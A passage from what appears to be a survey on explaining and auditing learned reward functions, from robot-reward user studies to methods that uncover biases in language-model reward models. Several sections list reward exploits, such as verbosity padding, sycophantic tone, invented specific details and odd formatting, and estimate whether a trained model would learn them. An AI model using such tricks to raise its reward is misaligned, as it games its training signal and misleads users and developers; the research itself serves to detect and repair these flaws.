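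### Pairs of trajectories from the same state

Each of Wehner's explanations pairs a short trajectory from the agent's actual run with a short alternative that starts in the same state, and shows the average reward per step for both. If a car averages 4 for driving straight and 2 for swerving towards the next lane, a reader might guess that the reward function penalises swerving.

The researchers chose whole trajectories because a simulator produces only trajectories that can happen, while an edited state may be unreachable. A single state also can't show whether the reward encourages a multi-step plan. But using only simulated trajectories would have ruled out the hand-drawn grids that exposed the error in the CoinFlipGoal network, because that game can't produce them. This restriction would therefore hide errors that matter only in a different environment.

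The pairs can also cause false alarms. Both members of a pair start in the same state but usually end in different ones, so potential shaping does not cancel out. In the earlier two-state shaping example, moving from A to B scores 1 higher than staying in A under the true reward and 10 higher under its most heavily shaped version, although the best policy is the same.

The researchers chose pairs by scoring each one on six criteria from the literature on explanation. The table also gives the weights that produced the most informative explanations.

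| Criterion | What the search favours | Weight |
|---|---|---|
| Validity | A large difference in average reward | 0.98 |
| Proximity | Similar positions, actions and surroundings | 0.98 |
| Sparsity | Short trajectories | 0.85 |
| Diversity | Pairs unlike those already shown | 0.58 |
| State importance | Starting states where the agent strongly prefers some actions | 0.53 |
| Realisticness | An alternative that earns more than the original | 0.30 |

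Let $\bar R(t)$ be the average reward of the original and $\bar R(t')$ that of the alternative. Validity is $|\bar R(t)-\bar R(t')|$ and realisticness is $\bar R(t')-\bar R(t)$. The two are equal when the alternative earns more and have opposite signs when it earns less. Realisticness is defined this way because an agent trained on the reward would tend to produce high-reward behaviour.

The more thorough of the two search algorithms adapts Monte Carlo tree search. From each state in the original run, it tries actions, completes each attempt with random moves, scores the resulting pair, and tries the actions that scored well more often. The simpler algorithm, Deviate and Continue, departs from the original path for three steps and then follows the agent's policy.

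An alternative that earns far more than the agent's own path could be an exploit the agent has not found. The tree search could discover one, but it skips actions the agent would almost never take, and the best weights put little emphasis on realisticness. The search is therefore better suited to explaining behaviour near the agent's current path than to finding a distant exploit.

### How much a neural network learned from 800 pairs

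The researchers tested the method in a small grid representing a burning building. The true reward is 10 for each person rescued and 1 for each step spent using a fire extinguisher. They trained a reward network on 1,000 expert trajectories, and each search algorithm produced 1,000 explanations of it. A second neural network, standing in for a human reader, trained on 800 of them.

This stand-in received 46 handmade features of each trajectory, such as the number of people saved and the average distance to the extinguisher, rather than the grid itself. It predicted each trajectory's average reward and the difference in reward between the two trajectories in a pair. The researchers scored its predictions by their correlation with the reward network's outputs, which is unaffected by differences in scale or zero point.

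*Counterfactual Explanations of Learned Reward Functions* (Wehner, 2023), a thesis on the same experiment, gives the exact correlations. When the test pairs were unseen but came from the same algorithm as the training pairs, the correlations were about 0.95 for every algorithm, including one that chose alternatives at random. The table shows the results on a mixed test set, with 200 pairs from each algorithm.

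| Source of training pairs | Predicting average reward | Predicting the difference |
|---|---|---|
| Tree search | 0.60 | 0.59 |
| Deviate and Continue | 0.51 | 0.53 |
| Random | 0.31 | 0.15 |

Predictions with a correlation of 0.60 account for 36% of the variance in the reward, compared with about 90% at 0.95. Even the lower figure may be inflated, because a third of the mixed test set came from the same algorithm as the training pairs. The tree search also took about 15 seconds per explanation, while Deviate and Continue took 5.

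Many local examples therefore gave an accurate account of similar behaviour and a rough account of other behaviour. In principle, they can reveal much more. If a reward is linear in $k$ known features, $k$ pairs with linearly independent feature differences are enough to work out every weight. For the robot whose learned reward is $-d+0.05v$, one pair that differs only in distance and another that differs only in speed would reveal the whole formula, including the term behind the exploit. But a reader who doesn't know that the reward is linear can't safely extend the pattern to a speed of 100.

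The experiment doesn't show how much the pairing itself helped, because the researchers did not train a stand-in on unpaired trajectories. When they replaced the neural network with a linear model, the correlations fell to between 0.1 and 0.4, and Deviate and Continue became the best source of explanations. Neither model could detect a feature missing from the list of 46 unless a listed feature correlated with it.

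To find out which criteria mattered, the researchers generated explanations with 30 random sets of weights. The neural network tended to learn most from explanations generated with a high weight on validity. Sparsity made little difference or did slight harm. The best set did give sparsity a high weight, but the researchers think this may be a fluke. They warn against dropping sparsity from explanations meant for people, who can compare only a few features at once.

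These results all come from one reward network in one environment. The score is also an average, so it can hide a mistake on a rare trajectory that an agent would exploit.

### Telling people the weights or showing them behaviour

Experiments with people have mostly used linear rewards, in which each feature has a fixed weight. *Explaining Reward Functions to Humans for Better Human-Robot Collaboration* (Sanneman and Shah, 2021) divides explanations of such rewards into two families. Feature-space explanations state the weights for all the features, for the most important ones, or for a few broader concepts that combine several features. Policy-space explanations show behaviour, such as the best and worst trajectories or a selection of important moments.

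They propose four tests of what a person has understood. The person describes how the robot makes decisions, picks and weights features from a list, chooses the best of several trajectories, and demonstrates the behaviour that the reward would rate highest. The score for the first two tests is the overlap between the person's answers and the truth:

$$\frac{|(F_H\cup W_H)\cap(F_R\cup W_R)|}{|(F_H\cup W_H)\cup(F_R\cup W_R)|}.$$

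Here $F$ is a set of features and $W$ is a set of statements about which of two features has the larger weight. The subscript $H$ marks the person's answers and $R$ marks the robot's actual reward. For the reward $-d+0.05v$, the correct answer has three items: distance, speed, and the statement that distance weighs more. Someone who names only distance scores 1/3. The score doesn't depend on how large the weights are or how fast the robot can go, so someone can give all three items, score 1, and still dismiss speed as unimportant.

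The demonstration test is more likely to reveal whether a person has seen the exploit. It compares the reward of the person's trajectory $\xi^H$ with that of the best trajectory $\xi^*$:

$$1-\frac{R(\xi^*)-R(\xi^H)}{R(\xi^*)}=\frac{R(\xi^H)}{R(\xi^*)}.$$

If the robot can circle very close to the target at a speed of 100, it earns almost 5 per step. A person who demonstrates resting on the target earns 0 and scores 0. But the score depends on the reward's arbitrary zero point. Adding 10 to every step's reward raises the score for the same demonstration to about 10/15, or 0.67.

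In *An Empirical Study of Reward Explanations With Human-Robot Interaction Applications* (2022), stating the reward directly was effective at every level of complexity, although rewards with more features increased people's workload and reduced their understanding. The results did not support Sanneman and Shah's expectation that stated weights would work better for simple rewards and shown behaviour would work better for complex ones. Explanations that used broader concepts led to better understanding than every other approach except direct statement. For complex rewards, they also reduced workload and received better ratings from participants.

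*Transparent Value Alignment* (Sanneman, 2023) extended the experiments to people doing several tasks at once or supervising several agents. The results suggest a trade-off between giving people complete information and keeping their workload down. Broader concepts were a promising compromise, but the right concepts depended on the task and the user. A statistical analysis of the four tests found two components, one for knowing the features and weights and another for knowing the resulting behaviour. People who can list a reward's weights may therefore still be poor at predicting an agent's behaviour.

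These results favour global explanations, but only for rewards with a short list of meaningful weights. A neural network has no such list, so people would have to learn the weights of a surrogate, which may be unfaithful to the network. The broader concepts may also be unfaithful, even when the reward is linear, because the 2021 design fits their weights by regression. For example, a concept that averages over a small term can hide it.

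People have more to infer when an explanation shows them behaviour. In *Reasoning about Counterfactuals to Improve Human Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022), participants knew which features a robot's reward used but had to infer the weights from demonstrations. They then predicted the robot's behaviour in new environments, at three levels of difficulty. Predicting new behaviour is closer to an auditor's task than describing the demonstrations, because an exploit usually appears in a situation the demonstrations didn't cover.

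### Choosing the moments and adding saliency maps

Someone has to choose which state a local explanation covers. *Local and Global Explanations of Agent Behavior*, by Huber, Weitz and colleagues, tested how much that choice matters, using agents that played Ms. Pac-Man. One agent trained on the normal game score. Another received reward only for eating power pills, which briefly let Pac-Man eat ghosts. A third lost an extra 100 points whenever a ghost caught it.

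The 133 participants watched short clips around five moments from each agent's play. Some saw moments chosen at random, and others saw moments chosen by HIGHLIGHTS-DIV, an algorithm that picks varied moments in which the agent's choice of action makes a large difference to its expected reward. Half of each group also saw saliency maps laid over the clips. The selected moments served as a global summary of the agent, and the maps served as local explanations.

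Participants then named the objects that mattered most to each agent, described its strategy in writing, and chose which of two agents should play for them. Seeing important moments led to significantly better answers about objects than seeing random moments. Important moments shown without saliency maps also helped people choose the better agent. Adding the maps made no significant difference on any task. There was a weak trend towards better descriptions of strategy when people saw both important moments and maps.

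Most participants didn't mention the maps when they justified their answers. Some were unsure what a map implied, such as whether an agent that "looked" around more would play better. To work out an agent's strategy from a map, the viewer has to guess how the highlighted object affects later moves.

The study covers explanations of agents, not of learned reward functions. A saliency map of a reward should be easier to interpret, since the reward doesn't depend on later moves. But the finding about choosing which moments to show probably applies to rewards too. In the Feeding task, for example, a map of the reward showed an obviously wrong sign only when the spoon was behind the person's mouth. HIGHLIGHTS-DIV might not select such a state for an auditor, because it chooses only from states a trained agent has visited.

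### Splitting the reward into named parts

Septon, Huber and colleagues (2022), in *Integrating Policy Summaries with Reward Decomposition for Explaining Reinforcement Learning Agents*, replaced the saliency maps with bar charts. Their agents learned a separate value for each part $c$ of the reward, such as speeding up or changing lanes, and chose actions by the total:

$$Q(s,a)=\sum_c Q_c(s,a).$$

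Here $Q_c(s,a)$ is the agent's estimate of the future reward of type $c$ after it takes action $a$ in state $s$. The bars show these values at one moment, so each chart is a local explanation.

The researchers ran studies with a driving simulator (127 participants) and Ms. Pac-Man (159 participants). As before, some people saw random moments and others saw important ones. Those without bars watched videos, while those with bars saw still images. For each pair of reward parts, participants said which one the agent valued more, or that it valued them equally.

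The bars significantly improved accuracy in both studies. Choosing important moments helped only in Ms. Pac-Man, and only for people without bars. Overall, bars with important moments were not significantly better than bars with random moments, though the combination may have helped with close comparisons. The table shows the share of correct answers for two close comparisons. The driving agent received 8 points for speeding up and 5 for changing lanes, and the Pac-Man agent valued eating ghosts slightly more than eating normal pills.

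| Explanation | Speeding up or changing lanes | Ghosts or normal pills |
|---|---|---|
| Random moments | 18% | 12% |
| Important moments | 26% | 30% |
| Random moments with bars | 44% | 20% |
| Important moments with bars | 55% | 31% |

Guessing among three possible answers would be right about 33% of the time. No group did better than that on the question about ghosts, so even the best explanation did not reliably reveal a small difference in priorities.

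The Pac-Man rewards also show why it can help to display expected totals. A normal pill was worth 1 point and a ghost between 20 and 160, yet an agent trained with these values concentrated on normal pills because the maze contains so many of them. Someone who read only the reward values might have predicted that it would concentrate on ghosts. The bars showing expected totals also reflect the environment, as does multiplying a reward's sensitivity by the range an agent can reach.

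These bars also explain agents, and they would be harder to produce for a learned reward function. They require a reward divided into named parts, but a typical reward network outputs a single number. The expected totals come from an agent that has already trained, so the agent may have learned an exploit by the time the bars show it.

### Studies since 2025 of people judging rewards

No published experiment seems to have given people a flawed reward network, shown them different explanations, and counted how many found the flaw. Muslimani, Johnstonbaugh and colleagues (2025) ran a similar experiment with hand-written reward functions in *Towards Improving Reward Design in RL*. They asked 11 reinforcement learning practitioners to choose between reward functions for Hungry-Thirsty, a test task for which earlier practitioners had struggled to write good rewards. The participants could read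 each function in full, and some of the time they also had a score for how well the function's ranking of trajectories matched a person's.

The score is a standard rank correlation:

$$\sigma=\frac{P-Q}{\sqrt{(P+Q+X_0)(P+Q+Y_0)}}.$$

$P$ counts the pairs that the reward and the person rank in the same order, and $Q$ counts those they rank in opposite orders. $X_0$ counts pairs tied only under the reward, and $Y_0$ counts pairs tied only for the person. For example, a reward might give 10 to a safe drive, 0 to a parked car and −50 to a crash. A driver who crashes 10% of the time averages $9-5=4$, which is more than the parked car's 0. If the person would rather leave the car parked but agrees with the reward on the other five pairs of these four options, the score is $(5-1)/6\approx0.67$.

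With the score, practitioners' success rate at choosing rewards that produced good agents rose by 41%. Their perceived workload was 1.5 times lower, and 82% preferred having the score to reading the reward functions alone. The sample is tiny, but the participants were specialists, and they read the exact code rather than a surrogate that could mislead them. Even a perfectly faithful global explanation may therefore leave a reader unsure what behaviour a reward will produce.

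The score is only as good as the set of trajectories that the person ranks. Like the accuracy test in Reacher, it can miss an exploit that none of those trajectories includes. Potential shaping does not affect the score if all the trajectories have the same distribution of starting states, which removes one source of false alarms.

People also tend to assume that changes to an agent are improvements. In *Assessing Policy Updates*, Solomon, Amir and Ben-Porat (2025) had participants correct an agent's moves in a grid with coloured balls and lava, then decide whether to accept an updated agent. The analysis covered 280 people, who knew the true reward for every ball and hazard. Some compared the old and new agents on the board they had just corrected. Others compared them on the board where the two agents' true scores differed most.

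A local demonstration on the familiar board helped people judge the agent's performance on that board but misled them about the agent as a whole. When an update made the agent worse on average across 18 boards, only 42.0% of decisions were correct in the group that saw the familiar board, compared with 72.7% in the group that saw the board with the largest difference. When the update was an improvement, people who saw the familiar board judged local performance correctly 89.8% of the time, compared with 77.7% for the other group.

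Both groups were about equally satisfied with what they saw, so asking people whether an explanation helped would not have revealed the difference. Producing the more useful demonstration also required the true reward, which the researchers used to find the board with the largest gap. An auditor of a learned reward could instead look for situations where two candidate rewards lead to very different behaviour, and ask a person which behaviour is better.

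A person may also find it easier to repair a reward after learning where the gap is. In Merker and colleagues' user study with a real robot arm, the software, rather than the participants, identified the feature the robot was uncertain about, such as distance to a laptop. People gave more informative new demonstrations after the robot named this feature than after watching its behaviour or receiving no guidance.

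*Asking Smarter Questions* (2026) applies a similar idea to preference comparisons. Participants answered ten questions in each of two coffee-carrying tasks, one where the robot's reward was unclear about the laptop and one where it was unclear about a nearby person. The study tests whether explaining a question's purpose leads to a more accurate reward, and whether people find explained questions easier to answer.

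## Explaining the reward models of language models

A language model's reward model scores a response to a prompt. Its input is a sequence of tokens (words and word fragments) rather than a short list of features such as distance and speed. A single token, like a single pixel, usually means little on its own, so most explanations describe responses by attributes that people can name, such as politeness or length. Changing an attribute is harder than moving an object in a simulator because it requires rewriting the text, which in practice another language model does.

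The zero point of the scores is arbitrary here too, and it can differ from prompt to prompt, because people compare only responses to the same prompt. A response that scores 5 on one prompt is therefore not necessarily better than a response that scores 3 on another.

### Rewriting a response along fifteen attributes

*Interpreting Language Reward Models via Contrastive Explanations* (Jiang, Bewley and colleagues, 2024) explains a reward model's preferences between pairs of responses, one pair at a time. For each of 15 attributes, including harmlessness, correctness and verbosity, GPT-4o finds the relevant words in each response and rewrites the text around them to make the higher-scoring response worse or the lower-scoring one better on that attribute. An edit is a counterfactual if it reverses the reward model's preference and a semifactual if it doesn't.

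The method found counterfactuals for both responses in 80% of comparisons about helpfulness, 69% of comparisons about harmlessness, and 33% of comparisons in a third dataset with much longer responses. Two simpler ways of rewriting never exceeded 26%.

To explain three small reward models globally, the researchers counted how often the edits for each attribute reversed a model's preference. On the harmlessness data, one model reacted most to edits concerning harm, sensitivity, neutrality and whether the response avoided the question. It was the only one of the three trained on that dataset, so the flip rates recovered a known difference between the models.

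The individual edits can also show differences between reward models that the original comparison does not. In one case, two reward models both favoured a response that withheld private information about a phone number, so both would pass an accuracy test on this pair. One model reversed its preference when the response became less appropriate or less assertive. The other reversed its preference only after edits to sensitivity and informativeness, so its preference seemed to depend more on privacy.

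But flip rates can miss an exploit that is visible in individual edits. For a prompt about betting on dog fights, the higher-scoring response avoided answering directly, and rewriting it with disrespectful language raised its score further. Two larger models, with 8 billion parameters each, showed similar flaws. Because the rewritten response still beats its rival, the edit counts as a semifactual and adds nothing to the flip rate, just like an edit with no effect. Jiang and colleagues acknowledge that their semifactuals do not separate these two cases. Recording the average signed change in score would preserve the difference.

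Flip rates also depend on how close the original scores are. An edit that always lowers the score by 1 reverses exactly the comparisons with a gap below 1. The same attribute can therefore look important on one dataset and unimportant on another.

### Cancelling the rewriter's own changes

A language model that rewrites a response often changes more than it should. *RATE* (Reber, Richardson and colleagues, 2024) gives an example in which the attribute is whether a film review starts with a vowel. One review started with "It" and was full of typos, and a reward model scored it −7.6. GPT-4o rewrote it to start with "Great" but also corrected the typos without being asked, and the score rose to −5.6. Comparing the two scores makes it look as if starting with a vowel lowers the score by 2 points.

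The researchers then had GPT-4o rewrite the new version to start with a vowel again. The result started with "It", had no typos and also scored −5.6. Comparing the two rewrites gives an effect of zero, as expected for an irrelevant attribute.

To see why this works, split the reward into a part $a$ that depends on the attribute and a part $b$ that depends on whatever else the rewriter might change. For a response $y$ that has the attribute, let $y'$ be the rewrite without it and $y''$ the second rewrite, which restores it. Then

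$$R(y)-R(y')=a(1)-a(0)+b(y)-b(y'),$$
$$R(y'')-R(y')=a(1)-a(0)+b(y'')-b(y').$$

In the first line, the difference in $b$ includes every typo the rewriter corrected. In the second line, both texts have been through the rewriter, so its side effects cancel on average. Reber and colleagues prove that this gives the right answer if the side effects don't depend on the direction of the rewrite and the reward is the sum of its two parts.

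One test of the method added typos to more and more of the words in reviews that started with a vowel. As the typos increased, the estimate from a single rewrite moved steadily away from zero, as did a simple comparison of average scores with and without the attribute, while the estimate from two rewrites stayed near zero. In another test, a single rewrite gave a nearly correct estimate of how length affects a sentiment classifier. The second rewrite therefore matters most when the rewriter's side effects affect the score and are linked to the attribute in the data. It is also cheap, since rewriting 25,000 reviews twice cost about $60.

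The correction can change which exploit an auditor expects. On several leading reward models, comparing averages gave a much larger effect for length than the double rewrite did. Reber and colleagues suggest that the well-known length bias may be mainly an artefact of such comparisons. If so, a language model would gain little from padding its answers, and a developer who penalised length could do harm. One reward model designed to reduce length bias improved less than it seemed to, and may have started to penalise complexity.

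Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026), in *One Bias After Another*, measured five high-quality reward models and found that biases in length, sycophancy and overconfidence persist. They also found biases towards the styles of particular models and biases related to the order of answers.

A corrected average can still miss an exploit. Suppose a reward model scores longer answers higher only when they are wrong, and few answers in the data are wrong. The average effect of length would then be close to zero, but a language model could still raise its score by lengthening its wrong answers. The proof doesn't cover this case if the rewriter's side effects include changes to correctness, because the effects of length and correctness aren't additive.

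### Proposing a rule and testing it twice

Both of these methods need someone to name the attributes in advance. *RewardExplainer* (He, Wu and colleagues, 2026) instead trains a small language model to propose its own rules. This explainer reads a prompt and two responses and describes behaviours that might account for the difference in score, such as answering the question directly before giving any context.

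Another language model then makes two edits to test each rule. It adds the behaviour to the lower-scoring response, which should raise the score, and removes it from the higher-scoring response, which should lower the score. In one example, the question was why cattle can fly. Adding "No—cattle cannot fly" to the start of a muddled answer raised its score from 0.3 to 3.0. Removing the direct answer from the start of the better response lowered its score from 7.1 to 5.8. The rule about answering directly passed both tests, although the first edit also made the muddled answer more clearly correct, which may account for part of the rise.

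The explainer learns in two stages. It first imitates rules that GPT-4o wrote for 4,825 pairs of responses. It then generates several rules for each of 4,000 pairs, and training makes it more likely to produce rules that pass both tests and less likely to produce the others.

The table shows the share of rules that passed both tests on 300 new pairs, with three rules per pair. The explainer is the version built on Qwen3-4B, a model with 4 billion parameters.

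| Source of the rules | FsfairX | Skywork 1.7B | RM-Mistral-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contrastive method | 21.1% | 23.1% | 19.2% |
| GPT-4o | 35.6% | 35.0% | 38.1% |
| Explainer, first stage only | 32.3% | 27.1% | 38.0% |
| Explainer, both stages | 48.4% | 41.4% | 42.9% |

The second stage improved results on all three reward models, but most proposed rules still failed. The best result for any reward model and any version of the explainer was 48.4%, for FsfairX. The contrastive method's low scores only partly assess it, because GPT-4o chose three of the method's 15 broad attributes for each pair and the tests treated them as rules.

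Passing is also easier than it may sound, because even a small change in the right direction counts. If edits moved the score up or down at random, and the two tests were independent, a quarter of the rules would pass both.

Requiring a rule to pass both tests gives some protection against the rewriter's side effects. Suppose a behaviour is worth $e$ points and the rewriter's other changes add $c$ points to any text it edits. Adding the behaviour changes the score by $e+c$, and removing it changes the score by $-e+c$. The rule passes both tests only if $e>|c|$. In the film review example, corrected typos would make a worthless rule pass one test and fail the other. But a correct rule with a small effect can also fail, so the failure rate overstates how many rules are wrong.

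In a separate check, a language model read one rule and both responses and judged which response fitted the rule better. In 91.6% of cases, it chose the response that FsfairX had scored higher. The rules therefore usually described a real difference between the two responses, but fewer than half described one that changed the score as predicted in both tests.

### From local rules to fifteen global ones

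He and colleagues also combined local rules into a global description of RM-Mistral-7B. They generated rules for 100 new pairs, turned each rule into a vector that represents its meaning, and grouped rules with similar vectors. One language model summarised each group. Another merged the summaries and discarded those that applied only to particular tasks or subjects, leaving 15 global rules.

Some of these rules describe good answers, such as breaking a process into ordered steps or giving concrete examples. Others are more suspicious, such as using a friendly, validating tone or stating a confidence level.

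The list of 15 rules would be hard to use for prediction because it has no weights or conditions. One rule favours direct answers with little commentary, another favours broader context, and a third favours extra explanation that adds little information. Each may be right for some prompts, but a reader can't tell which would prevail on a new one. The researchers tested local rules by editing responses, but they don't report how closely the 15 rules together match the reward model's behaviour. Discarding narrow rules is also risky in an audit, since an exploit may work only on one kind of prompt.

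They used stricter criteria to search 50 pairs for exploits, keeping a rule only if it passed both tests and the reward model had ranked the pair differently from the human judge. After merging similar rules, they had six suspected exploits for RM-Mistral-7B. The table illustrates them with edits to the answer "You can expect around 70% accuracy."

| Suspected exploit | Change to the answer |
|---|---|
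| Verbosity padding | Repeats the 70% estimate in other words |
| Polished prestige style | Replaces "can expect" with "may anticipate" |
| Contextual mirroring | Restates the earlier accuracy that the user mentioned |
| Scope broadening | Brings in other measures, such as precision and recall |
| Assertive decisiveness | Replaces "can expect" with "should expect" |
| Credibility through quantified uncertainty | Adds a confidence of roughly 80–90% |

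These tricks are more specific than an attribute like verbosity, and a developer could look for each one in a language model's output. But their descriptions don't specify when each trick works. Assertive wording and added uncertainty, for example, seem to conflict. A sample of 50 pairs would also miss most rare exploits.

### Gains on benchmarks after retraining

The researchers then used the suspected exploits to repair the reward models. They took pairs with known human preferences and had GPT-4o add one exploit to the rejected response. A pair stayed in the data only if a judge model still rated the other response better. They trained each reward model on these pairs mixed with an equal number of ordinary ones, and trained a control on the same total number of ordinary pairs.

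The table gives overall scores on RewardHackBench, which tests reward models on patterns such as broken reasoning, sycophancy and off-topic answers.

| Reward model | Original | Control | Targeted data |
|---|---|---|---|
| FsfairX | 70.2 | 74.8 | 77.8 |
| RM-Mistral-7B | 70.2 | 76.2 | 78.7 |
| Skywork 1.7B | 76.9 | 77.6 | 78.0 |

Training on targeted data beat the control by 3.1, 2.5 and 0.4 points. At least 60% of each model's improvement over the original could therefore have come from extra training on ordinary data. The comparison also doesn't include a measure of how much results vary between training runs, so Skywork's 0.4-point gain over the control may be noise.

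The results by category only partly matched the explanations. On sycophancy, targeted data beat the control by about 6 points for both FsfairX and RM-Mistral-7B. On style, targeted data did no better than the control for any of the three models, although several of the exploits found in RM-Mistral-7B concern style. Scores on JudgeBench, a test of general ability, stayed within 2 points of the original scores.

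### Searching a whole topic for biases

Wang, Arcuschin and Conmy (2026), in *Automatically Finding Reward Model Biases*, look for global rules from the start. They define a bias as an attribute $A$ that raises the reward on average but makes responses worse according to a judge, here the language model Claude Sonnet 4.5:

$$\mathbb E\bigl[R(x,y_{A=1})-R(x,y_{A=0})\bigr]>0\quad\text{and}\quad J(A)<\tfrac12 .$$

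Here $x$ is a prompt, the two responses differ mainly in whether they have the attribute, and $J(A)$ is how often the judge prefers the one that does. The judge is a proxy for the true reward, so the search targets likely exploits rather than harmless sensitivities. Both responses in a pair are rewrites of the same original, so side effects common to both should cancel, much as they do with a double rewrite.

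The search covers one topic at a time. A language model reads sampled responses with their scores and suggests attributes that might explain the high ones. The researchers measure each attribute's effect on the reward and on the judge, keep the most promising, and ask a language model for variations. They repeat this several times, then test the remaining attributes on new prompts, using rewriters from three companies.

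A search for biases in Skywork-V2-8B, which led a major reward model benchmark at the time, produced 17 candidates in 7 of 20 topics. Ten of them were statistically significant on the final test set for both the reward model and the judge.

The strangest preference was for three spaces between words in answers about politics. A fixed list of attributes would be unlikely to include it, and the search found it by accident, after one sampled response contained a typo. Typos lowered the reward by 0.40 and repeated words lowered it by 0.76, but extra spaces raised it by 0.91. The next variation, triple spaces, raised it by 0.41, though the judge preferred the triple-spaced version only 3% of the time.

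More worryingly, the search suggested that the reward model favoured unsourced quotations from officials on questions about made-up events. The researchers then wrote a broader attribute by hand, covering specific but false details about the event. Adding such details raised the reward by 2.52 on average, but the judge preferred responses with them only 16% of the time.

Averages over a wide range of prompts can hide such biases. Formatting an answer as a list did not clearly raise the reward across a broad mixture of prompts, but it raised the reward strongly in how-to guides. Wang and colleagues therefore searched for biases by topic, so each bias is global only within its topic.

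To see what the search might miss, the researchers added artificial biases to a reward model. The first step was most likely to suggest the right attribute when sizable shares of the sampled responses had it and lacked it. That step can't suggest an attribute that no sample contains, although later variations may produce one. With equal numbers of candidates, repeated variation seemed to work better than a single large batch of guesses, but the researchers ran each version only once.

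### Scoring every one-token answer

In *Reward Model Interpretability via Optimal and Pessimal Tokens*, Christian, Kirk and colleagues (2025) had ten reward models score every token in their vocabularies as an answer to "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" This avoids both rewriting and sampling. Each model scored about 128,000 or 256,000 answers, depending on the size of its vocabulary. For this small set of inputs, the results are complete and exactly faithful, because they are the reward models' own outputs.

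Two reward models from the same developer ranked answers very differently. One put "LOVE" first and placed words for violence and slurs near the bottom. The other put "freedom" first, and its lowest-scoring answers were mostly fragments of computer code but also included "homosexuals". As in the grid task with lava, an explanation of one reward model may be of little help in understanding another.

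The models also tended to give common words higher scores than rare ones. After the researchers controlled for how positive each word was, this effect remained in two to eight of the ten models, depending on the wording of the question. They suspect it comes from the language models that the reward models are built on. *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining* (2026) uses the same exhaustive search and adds controlled training experiments, which trace value biases to the same source.

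Christian and colleagues compared the reward models with people, using 1.8 million choices that visitors to a website had made between pairs of things, people and concepts. The rank correlation averaged 0.29 between the reward models and the visitors, and 0.55 between pairs of reward models. "Black people" ranked around 203rd among visitors, but around 6,591st out of more than 7,000 among the models. The researchers suggest that training for harmlessness taught the models to avoid terms that often appear in offensive text. The visitors were not a representative sample of the public, so their choices are an imperfect stand-in for the true reward.

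A complete ranking of one-token answers gives little information about longer ones. The model that ranked "LOVE" first gave it a score of 4.6. The researchers then used gradient-guided token swaps to search for three-token answers to the same question, and found that "LIFE" with a formatting mark and a full stop scored 9.4. That model has about 17 quadrillion possible three-token answers, too many to check them all. When the question had no one-word limit, a search over longer strings found an ungrammatical answer that scored 9.7 and ended with "Cheers friend!" High-scoring nonsense like this is a candidate exploit that the one-token ranking did not reveal.

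### Trees and concepts fitted to preferences

Decision trees can summarise preferences over longer responses if a few attributes capture what matters. Besides building the tree-based reward model described earlier, Li fitted small trees to the choices of language models acting as judges, using human ratings of the same five qualities. The trees for people and for GPT-4o both split first on helpfulness, then on correctness and coherence. The tree for Llama-3.1-8B split first on verbosity.

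This suggests that a language model trained on Llama-3.1-8B's preferences might learn to exploit them by writing longer answers. But a tree over five attributes can't reveal a preference for triple spaces, however accurately it predicts ordinary choices. Li's own tree-based reward model scored 95.4 on the benchmark RewardBench, and the model it was built on scored 94.3. These scores measure accuracy on prepared pairs and don't show how the reward would hold up if a language model were trained on it.

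In *Multi-Domain Explainability of Preferences*, Calderon, Ein-Dor and Reichart (2025) use a language model to identify concepts that distinguish chosen from rejected responses. They then model how these concepts relate to preferences and use the result to produce local and global explanations.

*Learning interpretable descriptions of human preferences* uses sparse autoencoders, networks that re-express a vector as a combination of a few features from a large set. When applied to the text of responses in six preference datasets, the autoencoders produced features that people can describe in words, such as using headers and several paragraphs. In each dataset, 5 to 10 of these features accounted for much of the preference signal. The method explains the preference data, but a reward model trained on the same data may have learned something else. Wang and colleagues also used sparse autoencoders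 to look for undesirable features that raise the reward, but had less success than with their search.

### Whether a language model would learn the exploit

In their experiments, Jiang, Reber, He, Wang, Christian, Li and their colleagues never trained a language model with the reward model they were studying to see whether a predicted exploit appeared. Reber and colleagues say it is unclear how a measured sensitivity would affect a trained model's behaviour, and Christian and colleagues raise the same doubt about their token rankings. Wang and colleagues warn that a language model may never learn some of the biases they found, because it would almost never write responses that show them.

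If a behaviour adds $\Delta$ to the score of any response, training with a penalty of strength $\beta$ multiplies its odds by $e^{\Delta/\beta}$, according to the formula introduced earlier for robots.

Suppose $\beta=0.5$, and a language model initially invents details in 10% of its answers about made-up events and uses triple spaces in one in a million of its answers about politics. With the measured effects of 2.52 and 0.41, invented details would rise to about 94% of answers, but triple spaces only to about two in a million. With a weaker penalty of $\beta=0.02$, the best policy would use triple spaces in 99.9% of answers, but training might never find it because the model so rarely produces an example to reinforce.

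To predict whether a model will exploit a bias, an auditor therefore needs to know the size of the bias, how often the initial model shows the behaviour, and how strong the penalty will be. The auditor can measure how often the behaviour occurs before training by sampling responses, as Luo and colleagues did with robot trajectories.

Tests on prepared pairs can even get the direction of a bias wrong. In *Alignment Tampering* (2026), four reward models gave lower average scores to responses containing a particular keyword, but all four favoured the biased responses in best-of-$N$ sampling.
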